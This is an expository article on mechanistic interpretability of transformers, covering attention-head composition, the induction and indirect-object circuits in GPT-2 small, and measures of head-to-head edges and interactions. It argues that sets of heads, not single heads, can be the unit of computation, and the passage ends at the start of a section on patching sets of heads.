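# Group-level circuit analysis: sets of attention heads as units of computation in transformers

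## Attention heads, the residual stream and circuits drawn as graphs

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at every token position, a score called a logit for each token that might come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The transformer computes the logits using a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from some token positions to others, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144.

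Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what each part of a model does. They usually describe their findings as a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they claim carries out a given behaviour. They tend to draw the circuit as a graph, with a node for each attention head and an edge wherever one head's output influences a later head. How well the graph represents the circuit depends on how heads exchange information.

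### The residual stream

At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as an embedding of the token (in GPT-2, of the token and its position). Every head and every MLP computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. If $x_i$ is the residual stream entering layer $i$, $h_{i,j}$ is head $j$ of that layer and $m_i$ is the output of its MLP, then

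$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i) + m_i .$$

After the last layer, a matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into logits. That vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the components.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built circuit analysis on this sum in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Code usually stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one big output matrix, but they pointed out that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding up the outputs. So one can multiply a single head's output by $W_U$ to see which tokens the head directly promotes. Information stays in the stream until some component writes its negative, so a head in layer 9 can read what a head in layer 2 wrote. But two heads need not interact at all, because a typical head in their models worked with 64 dimensions of a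 768-dimensional stream, which leaves plenty of room to write where another head does not read.

The model normalises the residual stream vector before each read. Most of that operation can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but the rescaling cannot, so how strongly a later head receives one term of the sum depends on all the other terms.

### Inside one head

Take a head at token position $i$, and write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$.

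1. The head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ from its own position, and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ from every position up to and including $i$. A mask hides later positions.
2. The dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$ is the score of position $j$. (GPT-2 also divides it by a constant.)
3. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern.
4. The head computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each position and mixes the values by weight: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
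5. It multiplies the mixture by $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

The four matrices act only in pairs. The score is $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$ with $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, and the output is $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ with $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. $W_{QK}$ determines which positions the head attends to, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it moves from them.

This split can cause errors, which Elhage and colleagues found to be very common in one-layer models. Suppose a head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". At both "in" and "at", it attends back to "keep" and moves the same information, which makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely. The head therefore also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

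### Composition and the induction circuit

A head in the first layer can read only embeddings, but heads in later layers can also read the output of earlier heads from the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three forms by which of the later head's matrices takes in the earlier output. In Q-composition the output enters the queries, and in K-composition it enters the keys, so both alter the attention pattern. In V-composition it enters the values and alters the information the later head moves.

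The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Imagine a tokenizer that splits the name Dursley into *D*, *urs* and *ley*, and a text in which the name has already appeared once. At the second *D*, the circuit raises the logit of *urs*. Two heads in different layers suffice:

1. At the first *urs*, a previous-token head attends one position back and writes information about *D* into the residual stream at *urs*.
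2. At the second *D*, an induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token.
3. The induction head's keys read what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at the first *urs* encodes "preceded by *D*" and matches the query.
4. The induction head attends to *urs*, and its $W_{OV}$ copies that token to the output.

K-composition links the two heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by two behaviours, prefix matching (attending to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one) and copying.

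*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) also describes a Q-composition version. A duplicate-token head at the second *D* attends to the first *D* and writes that token's position to the residual stream. The induction head builds its query from that position, shifted forward by one, and so again attends to *urs*.

The minimal circuit doesn't use V-composition. It would if the induction head, having attended to *urs*, copied what the previous-token head had written there instead of *urs* itself. Information about the first *D* would then move first to *urs* and from there to the second *D*. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because it has its own attention pattern (the product of the two heads' patterns) and its own $W_{OV}$ (the product of the two heads' matrices). They wrote that V-composed heads "really act more like a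 single unit". These pairs contributed little in their small two-layer model, but they guessed that the pairs would matter more in larger models.

The evidence for the induction circuit is good. The induction heads in that two-layer model had weights that matched and copied tokens as the theory requires, and they worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help. But describing the circuit as a pair of heads is a simplification. After fixing a bug in their code, the researchers reported that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

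Larger models contain more varied induction heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found some heads that copy whole words and others that copy single tokens. When they ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied verbatim. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found induction heads throughout Anthropic's commercial model Claude Haiku 3.5. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in later layers match more loosely. One later head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the words rhyme.

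### Ablation, patching and path patching

A head's attention patterns and weights suggest what it does. Researchers test whether the model's output depends on the head by changing the head's activity and checking whether the output changes.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, which is crude because later components may depend on its average output. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. If a head normally writes a particular name into the residual stream, mean ablation removes the information about which name it is but keeps the information that it is a name.

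Patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted one. Denoising inserts an activation from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run. If the model then answers "Rome", that activation was sufficient to restore the answer. Noising inserts an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run. If the model no longer answers "Rome", the original activation was necessary for that answer.

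Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose an output needs both head A and head B. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one restores nothing. If either head is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising one at a time has no effect because the other still supplies the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that researchers often find a patch that shifts the output, which gives them one way to influence the behaviour, and describe it as *the* mechanism, although other pathways might serve as well.

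An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. Path patching limits the change to the route from one sender to one receiver, so it tests an edge of the graph rather than a node. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique, which takes two runs of the original prompt. In the first, every head is frozen at its normal output except the sender, which gets its output from a second prompt, and the receiver's resulting output is recorded. In the second, only the receiver is changed, to match the recorded output. In the induction circuit, one can corrupt the previous-token head's output only where it enters the induction head's keys. If copying then fails, it depends on the K-composition edge.

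### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to study indirect object identification (IOI), and the circuit they found with it has been the field's test case ever since. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A simple procedure for solving the task is to list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

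The measure is the logit difference, the logit of the indirect object (Mary) minus that of the subject (John). Over 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the indirect object the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John.

The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. A head class is a set of heads that share a label because they play the same role in the task. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

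| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | copy information about the subject to the token after its first mention |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | at the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | at the second "John", attend to the token after the first, and signal the repetition |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | at the last token, attend to the second "John" and steer the Name Movers away from the subject |
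| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | at the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | attend like Name Movers but push the name's logit down |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | copy the name when the Name Movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. Path patching from each head directly to the logits identified the Name Movers, which put a name they attend to among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then traced the Name Movers' queries back to the four S-Inhibition Heads. The S-Inhibition Heads depend mainly on their values, which come from the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, and the Induction Heads' keys depend on the Previous Token Heads. The circuit therefore contains K-composition,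 V-composition and Q-composition, in that order from input to output.

The S-Inhibition Heads mostly send a pointer to a position in the sentence. Patching in their outputs from altered sentences separated two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name itself, and the position signal had more than twice the effect. The circuit uses the Induction Heads to supply this position signal, not for their textbook function of predicting the next token.

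When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, using sentences with three unrelated names as the reference, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. This is weak evidence that the circuit is complete, because a smaller circuit without the Negative and Backup heads scored about as well. They therefore added a harder test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit is complete, the removal should affect both equally. It did for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a greedy search found sets for which the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, compared with the intact model's logit difference of 3.56. Those sets usually mixed heads from several classes. The experiments also left the MLPs intact, and the model cannot do the task when all MLPs after the first layer are removed.

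A correct prediction supports this account. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, then a second mention of Mary should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 small rank the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, while an extra mention of John did not worsen its performance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

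*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) still uses Wang and colleagues' labels to identify heads. The famous diagram of the circuit groups its 26 heads by class, with one box per class and arrows between the boxes. Researchers defined the classes by inspecting attention patterns and path-patching results, and some are loose: Wang and colleagues called heads 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" Induction Heads, and less than a tenth of 5.8's attention goes to the relevant token.

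Other results also challenge treating a single head as the unit of computation. Luger and colleagues describe an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the two halves of a year such as 1776, joins the pieces of long words, and helps to measure the width of a line of text. A graph that represents this head as one node combines these three unrelated behaviours.

A circuit graph can also lack an edge between heads that work together. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny one-layer models on a symbolic version of the indirect-object task. The one-head model gave the two names equal probability. The two-head model was always right: one head promoted both names, the other promoted the correct name and suppressed the wrong one, and their contributions to the wrong name roughly cancelled when added. Heads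 in the same layer cannot receive each other's output, so a graph of this model has no edge between the two heads.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into small functional pieces. The pieces in its attention layers typically spanned several heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, gives a reason to expect this. In transformers trained on processes whose correct computation is known in advance, the task fixed only the heads' combined contribution, leaving considerable freedom in how it was divided among them. Should the nodes of a circuit graph then be single heads or sets of heads, and how could one test whether a set is the right one?

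## What an edge between two heads measures

The diagram of the indirect-object circuit has an arrow from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers. That arrow represents a set of edges between single heads, such as 8.10 → 9.9, each with a direction and a numerical strength. The earlier head in an edge is the writer, and the later one is the reader. Researchers compute the strength in several ways, and a pair of heads can score high on one measure and low on another.

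| Edge measure | Computed from | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Composition score | weights | the reader responds strongly to the directions in which the writer writes most strongly |
| Projection kernel | weights | the space the writer writes to and the space the reader reads from overlap widely |
| Path-patching effect | a prompt and an altered version of it | changing what the writer sends to the reader changes the model's output |
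| Single-pass attribution | one run on one prompt | the writer supplied much of what made the reader attend where it did, or of the final logit |

### Edges read from the weights

Let $W$ be the writer's $W_{OV}$ and $R$ the matrix through which the reader takes in its input. The composition score is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For K-composition $R$ is the reader's $W_{QK}$, for Q-composition its transpose, and for V-composition the reader's $W_{OV}$, so each pair of heads has three scores. If the reader's matrix sends everything the writer can write to zero, then $RW = 0$ and $C = 0$.

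A high score shows that one head can read what another writes, but not that it does, because the formula doesn't include attention patterns. The reading head may never attend to the position where the other head writes.

In GPT-2 small the raw score isn't even a good guide to the channels. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, computed it for pairs of heads that path patching had already linked, and those pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones. A head's $W_{OV}$ has rank 64. If two heads communicate through one or two of those dimensions, the rest can drown out the signal. Merullo and colleagues therefore used the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces:

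$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^T .$$

Each piece reads along one direction $v_i$, writes along one direction $u_i$, and has a strength $s_i$. When the composition score was computed piece by piece, one piece of S-Inhibition Head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average with Name Mover 9.9. The other S-Inhibition Heads showed the same pattern. Duplicate Token Head 3.0 had two such pieces in its value connection to the S-Inhibition Heads. But the K-composition edge from Previous Token Head 4.11 to Induction Head 5.5, the textbook case of composition, had no outlier.

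The channels also had causal effects. Merullo and colleagues measured how much more 9.9 attended to the indirect object than to the first mention of the subject. Deleting the best-scoring piece from one S-Inhibition Head generally cut this difference by 7–14%, although deleting the piece from 7.3 had little effect. When they kept only the best-scoring pieces of the S-Inhibition Heads and deleted the others, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. They also replaced the output of 8.10 with a multiple of its one channel direction. The multiple determined whether 9.9 avoided the first name or the second, regardless of what the names were.

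A harder task needed several heads. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, then the same list shuffled with one object missing, and the model had to name the missing object. By scaling the channel of a single S-Inhibition Head, they could steer head 9.9 to the first or last object but not reliably to those in between. With the channels of three heads, which span a three-dimensional space, they could steer it to the middle objects as well. Setting the three channels according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. Even in perhaps the best case for pairwise edges, then, the model encodes an object's place in the list jointly across three heads.

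Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, blame a different property of the composition score, its weighting of directions by strength. Suppose one head writes along direction 1 with strength 10 and along direction 2 with strength 1. A second head reads direction 1 with strength 10 and an unrelated direction with strength 1. A third reads direction 2 with strength 10 and the unrelated direction with strength 1. Each reader shares exactly one direction with the writer, but their composition scores with it are 0.99 and 0.099.

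The projection kernel discards the strengths. It compares the 64-dimensional space spanned by the writer's $W_O$ with the one spanned by the reader's $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$. First find the unit vector in each space such that the angle between the two vectors is as small as possible, and call that angle $\theta_1$. Then repeat among the directions perpendicular to those already chosen, to get $\theta_2$ and so on. The kernel is

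$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i .$$

It runs from 0 for perpendicular spaces to 64 for identical ones. If the spaces share $k$ directions and are otherwise perpendicular, it equals $k$, so it is 1 for both readers in the example above. For two random 64-dimensional spaces inside GPT-2's 768 dimensions, it averages $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$.

Over all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures agree well, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, which are the pairs used in diagrams, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Yamagiwa and colleagues drew wiring diagrams from the 20 highest-scoring pairs for each type of composition. The projection-kernel diagram contains several edges that circuit researchers would hope to see, such as those from 8.10 to Name Mover 9.6 and from Previous Token Heads to Induction Heads. Head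 4.7 also stood out because it had edges to and from many other heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues checked its attention pattern and found that each position mostly attends to itself.

A numerical test labelled 36 of the 144 heads as having a role in the indirect-object task. The projection kernel and the composition score were each used to rank all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each ranking was scored on how well it picked out the labelled heads. The average area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.395 for the projection kernel and 0.265 for the composition score. A random ranking would get roughly 0.25, because a quarter of the heads had labels. The projection kernel also had the higher average in two other small open models, BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190). These results are decent evidence that the kernel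 finds the right heads, but weaker evidence about edges, because a pair counts in the kernel's favour if the heads have labels, whether or not the circuit connects them.

The value edges gave the worst results. Only one of the top 20 joined two labelled heads, and they did not include the value connection from the Duplicate Token Heads to the S-Inhibition Heads, which Merullo and colleagues had found in the same weights. The connection was probably missed because a two-dimensional channel can add at most 2 to a sum that can reach 64.

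Cutting the list at 20 is also arbitrary. Yamagiwa and colleagues got a sparse diagram with 10 edges per type and a very dense one with 30. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) instead applies a statistical test to every candidate edge in GPT-2 and keeps 1,051 of 28,512.

Both measures have limitations in newer architectures. Many models encode each token's position by rotating its queries and keys, so no single $W_{QK}$ applies to every pair of positions, and Merullo and colleagues could not compute their Q- and K-composition scores for these models. In models with grouped-query attention, all the heads in a key-value group share their key and value weights. The projection kernel uses only the reading head's key weights for K edges and value weights for V edges, so it gives every head in the group identical incoming K and V edges.

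### Edges measured on prompts

Path patching shows whether the model uses a channel between two heads, and it measures the strength of that edge as the average change in the logit difference. Wang and colleagues let the effect of a patch travel through the residual stream and MLPs, but not through other heads. A strong path-patching edge can therefore join two heads whose weights barely overlap, if an MLP between them transforms the signal.

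An edge's strength also depends on the prompts. Wang and colleagues altered their prompts by substituting three unrelated names, so their edges measure the effect of whatever differs between a sentence with a repeated name and one without. The receiver can also be a set of heads. When they traced the S-Inhibition Heads, they patched one candidate head at a time into the queries of the Name Movers as a class, so the arrow between those two classes already measures an effect on all of the Name Movers together.

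Path patching needs many runs and a well-chosen alternative prompt. Attribution methods instead use the model's ordinary run on one prompt and estimate how much each component contributed. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that most upstream heads in GPT-2 small write at least a little into each later head's query or key space, so listing every head that does so is not enough to trace a circuit. They filtered these contributions using the singular value decomposition of the later head's $W_{QK}$. On a given pair of tokens, usually 20 or fewer of its 64 directions accounted for the attention score, and often only two or three. The directions that mattered varied with the input, so ranking them from the weights alone cannot identify the ones in use on a particular prompt.

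Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed this approach into a method called ACC++ (from attention-causal communication). To explain why a head at one position, the destination, attends to another, the source, it works as follows:

1. Write the residual stream at the destination as the sum of the outputs of all earlier components.
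2. Project each output onto each singular direction of the reader's $W_{QK}$. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Calculate what each candidate adds to the attention score of every position, because softmax makes the positions compete.
4. Rank the candidates with Integrated Gradients, a method that estimates each input's share of a nonlinear output by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input.
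5. Remove candidates from the top of the ranking, recalculating the attention weight each time, until it falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become the edges.

ACC++ does the same on the source side, then repeats the process from the heads it has just found. Its edges explain where heads attend but don't cover V-composition. The trace stops at MLPs and doesn't explain what caused their signals.

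The resulting circuits are much smaller than those of the earlier ACC method. On the indirect-object task, the average graph shrank from 639 edges to 154 for GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 for Gemma-2 2B. Most connections used a single singular direction. A language model wrote short descriptions of the signals, and these passed a test against random contexts for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

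Because ACC++ works on single prompts, it can also reveal variation that an average over prompts hides. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, one for prompts that mention the indirect object first ("Mary and John … John gave") and one for prompts that mention it second. Name Mover 9.9 took part in both but received very different signals, so an edge into 9.9 averaged over both kinds of prompt mixes two mechanisms. In a prompt with "Jack and Kelly … Jack gave a basketball to", four heads each marked "Kelly" as the second item of a pair. Head 8.6 wrote the same feature at the final "to", and the match made 9.9 attend to "Kelly". When the indirect object came first, the circuit relied on more general cues about parallel structure.

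Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, start from the logit and pass credit backwards through the model, recording whether it enters each head through its queries, keys or values. They tested the method on GPT-2 small with 100 indirect-object prompts, ranking the upstream heads by credit. The S-Inhibition Heads had a median rank of 1 in the Name Movers' queries and appeared every time, but in the Name Movers' keys their median rank was 10 and they appeared 48% of the time. Duplicate Token Heads ranked first in the S-Inhibition Heads' values, and Previous Token Heads ranked third in the Induction Heads' keys. Wang and colleagues had found the same connections, with the same types of composition, by path patching.

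The match depends on leaving out the heads of the first layer, which received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the task. When Chen and colleagues switched to sentences with three different names, the heads Wang and colleagues had identified in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while first-layer heads appeared about as often as before. Chen and colleagues suggest that these first-layer heads act like a constant bias, so a head can contribute a lot without having anything to do with the task.

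They also compared their edge scores with ablations in five Pythia models (a family of open research models) from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Removing a component's output from the input of later attention layers harmed the model's predictions more when the component had a higher score, with average rank correlations within layers of 0.72 to 0.86. This is the largest causal test of edge scores described here, but it used each component's total score across all the later heads it feeds, and that total could be right even if its division among those heads were wrong.

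### An attention score is a sum over pairs of writers

Pairwise edges have recovered real structure, most convincingly where weights, attribution and path patching all identify the same connection. But an edge assigns a single number to a pair of heads, one writer and one reader, and the attention formula does not separate into one term per pair.

Take a reader with its query at one position and a key at another, and leave normalisation aside for the moment. The residual streams at the two positions are sums of writes, $x_q = \sum_i a_i$ and $x_k = \sum_j b_j$. Substituting both into the attention score gives

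$$x_q^T W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_i \sum_j a_i^T W_{QK}\, b_j .$$

Each term belongs to a pair of components, one at each position. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the components at each position are the embedding, 108 earlier heads and 9 earlier MLPs. That makes 118 components per position and 13,924 terms. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expansion with learned features in place of heads.

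Now remove writer $i$ from the query side. The score falls by

$$a_i^T W_{QK} \sum_j b_j ,$$

which contains everything that all the other components wrote at the key. The same write $a_i$ can raise the score, lower it or leave it alone, depending on those other writes. In the "Jack and Kelly" prompt, what 8.6 writes at "to" has its effect because other heads have written the matching feature at "Kelly".

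Suppose head A writes at the query position, head B writes at the key position, and their joint term adds 4 to the score while every other term is zero. Removing A, B, or both lowers the score by 4. Each head's edge has a correct strength of 4, but the two strengths add up to 8, twice the heads' combined effect. A and B also need not have an edge between them, as with the two heads in Adhikari's one-layer model.

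Attribution methods need a convention to settle this. ACC++ scores each write on one side while holding the other side at its actual value. Chen and colleagues give a third of the credit to each of the queries, keys and values. Both choices are reasonable, but Chen and colleagues assumed the equal thirds rather than measuring them in the model.

Normalisation adds a dependence even between writers on the same side, because it divides the whole vector by a measure of its size. Suppose the stream consists of two perpendicular writes with lengths 3 and 4, and the reader responds only to the first. The total length is 5, so the reader receives $3/5 = 0.6$. Removing the second write reduces the total length to 3 and raises the reader's input to 1, an increase of two thirds. Neither weight-based measure captures this effect, because the overlap between the second write and the reader is zero. Chen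 and colleagues hold the size constant in their calculations, and Kamath and colleagues replace the normalisation with a linear approximation; both choices keep the sum intact by leaving out the effect.

### Ten heads and one key

Softmax can make a large joint effect look negligible when one measures the edges singly. Suppose a reader chooses among 21 keys. Ten upstream heads each add 0.8 to the score of one key, which therefore has a score of 8, and the other 20 keys have a score of 0. The attention to the favoured key is

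$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + 20} \approx 0.993 .$$

Removing one of the ten heads lowers the score to 7.2 and the attention by 0.008, to 0.985. The heads are identical, so each of the ten edges has a strength of 0.008, and the strengths sum to 0.08. But removing all ten heads gives every key a score of 0 and lowers the attention by 0.946, to $1/21 \approx 0.048$. This drop is almost twelve times the sum of the single effects.

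| Heads removed | Score of the key | Attention to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 0.931 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.732 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 0.355 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.048 |

Dropping every edge weaker than 0.01 would delete all ten and leave the reading head's attention to this key unexplained. The edges have yet another strength if we start with none of the ten heads writing. Restoring a single head then raises attention from 0.048 to 0.100, so each edge has a strength of 0.052.

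The strength of these edges also depends on the other keys. If one of the 20 competitors also had a score of 8, the favoured key would start with an attention of 0.498, and removing one head would lower it by 0.19. The edge would be more than twenty times as strong, even though the writing head, the reading head and what is written are unchanged. A head that adds 0.8, or any other amount, equally to the scores of all 21 keys has no effect on attention. ACC++ and Chen and colleagues' edge score account for the other keys by looking across positions, whereas Kamath and colleagues say their method does not yet automatically identify the important competition between positions.

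ACC++ also deals with part of the ten-head problem, because it removes candidates cumulatively and recalculates the softmax each time. With a threshold of 0.5, it would continue past the first few tiny effects and stop after removing the seventh head, when attention falls from 0.551 to 0.355. It would then report seven edges and omit three heads that do exactly the same thing. Removing those seven is enough to make attention collapse, but the choice of seven is arbitrary because all ten heads contribute equally.

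Removing one head causes a fall of 0.008 and removing ten causes a fall of 0.946, so adding up a fixed strength for each edge cannot match both results. It is easy to measure the ten heads as a set by removing them all, but harder to find the set, because a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has 108 heads upstream, which form about 39 trillion sets of ten.

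## Why the effects of single heads do not add up

If the ten heads in that example are all in the same layer, a circuit graph has no edges between them, even though each head matters more when fewer of the others remain.

"Pairwise" can therefore refer to edges or to interactions. An edge is a channel from one head to another. Two heads interact if removing both changes the output by more or less than the sum of the changes from removing each alone. A working edge normally produces an interaction, because a head that acts only through a later head has no effect once the later head is removed. But heads can also interact without an edge, as these ten do, and some groups appear in neither kind of pairwise measurement.

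### One head patched in two directions

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) analyse patching using causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that goes around it. Here the cause is the change of prompt and the mediator is a single head. They call the route around the head the bypass, and it consists of the residual stream and the other heads in the same layer.

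Let $a$ be the clean prompt and $a'$ the corrupted one. $Y(a)$ is the output on the clean prompt, for example a logit difference. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the output when the model runs on the clean prompt but head $M$ has its activation from the corrupted one. Noising and denoising then measure two different quantities:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is how far the output falls when this head is corrupted and the rest of the model is not. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is how far the output rises when this head is clean and the rest is not. Their difference is the interaction (INT):

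$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

A positive INT means the head has a larger effect when the rest of the model has the clean prompt's information, and a negative INT means it has a smaller one, perhaps because other heads already do the same job. For each of the ten heads, with attention to the favoured key as the output, NIE is 0.008, PIE is 0.052 and INT is −0.044. The gap between PIE and NIE can be large in a real model. In GPT-2 small, Name Mover 9.9 has a PIE of 2.58 on the indirect-object task but an NIE of only 0.29.

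PIE isolates the path through a head but measures it in a run where everything else is corrupted. A head that needs a partner will have a PIE near zero if the partner's activation is corrupted too, so PIE can miss part of what the head does, although the names could suggest that PIE is the head's true effect and INT a contamination. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report INT rather than try to remove it.

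### When a head's effect does not depend on the rest

INT has a simple form. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the head's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in the bypass, and $\Psi$ the function that turns the residual stream after the head into the final output. Then

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^T\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B ,$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the region between the four runs. Second derivatives measure curvature, so INT depends on how far the head moves, how far the bypass moves, and how curved the rest of the model is between those points.

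A two-number example shows the effect of the curvature. Let $m$ be what the head writes and $b$ what the bypass carries, and suppose the corruption changes both from 1 to 0. If the output is $m + b$, NIE and PIE are both 1 and INT is 0. If the output is the product $mb$, NIE is 1, PIE is 0 and INT is 1. Transformers contain many such products, including the product of queries and keys.

INT is exactly zero if changing the prompt leaves either the head's output or the bypass unchanged. It is also zero if the effects of the two changes on $\Psi$ add up, which happens whenever $\Psi$ is affine (linear plus a constant) over the region. If $\Psi$ is nearly affine, INT is small unless the changes are very large.

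Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how much this matters by ranking all the heads in a model by mean NIE and again by mean PIE. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical.

| Task | What the corrupted prompt changes | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word, between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | swaps the names | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
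| Indirect object | substitutes three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | substitutes three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | the last two digits of a year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Greater-than | the last two digits of a year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the greater-than task, the model should complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The corrupted prompt has 01 in place of 32.

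Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the similarity between clean and corrupted prompts, which makes $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ small. The two indirect-object rows for GPT-2 small support this explanation, because only the corruption differs between them. The greater-than rows fit less well, as their clean and corrupted prompts differ by just two digits. A numerical measure of similarity would make the explanation more convincing. The correlation also counts every head equally, including the many with almost no effect, but PIE and NIE also disagree about heads with larger effects. Head 9.9, for example, ranks first by PIE and twelfth by NIE.

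Choosing very similar prompts reduces INT but doesn't solve the problem. When the prompts differ only in that the names are swapped, both contain a repeated name, and noising no longer ranks any of the four Induction Heads among the top 26.

INT is also mostly absent from Tracr models, which are popular for testing circuit-finding methods. Tracr compiles hand-written algorithms into transformer weights, so researchers can check whether a method finds a circuit they already know. Each variable in a Tracr model has its own part of the residual stream, perpendicular to the others, so effects tend to add. INT was below 0.00001 throughout in 99 of the 129 Tracr programs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined. A method that scores well on those programs may never have been tested on heads that interact.

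### Patching a set of heads

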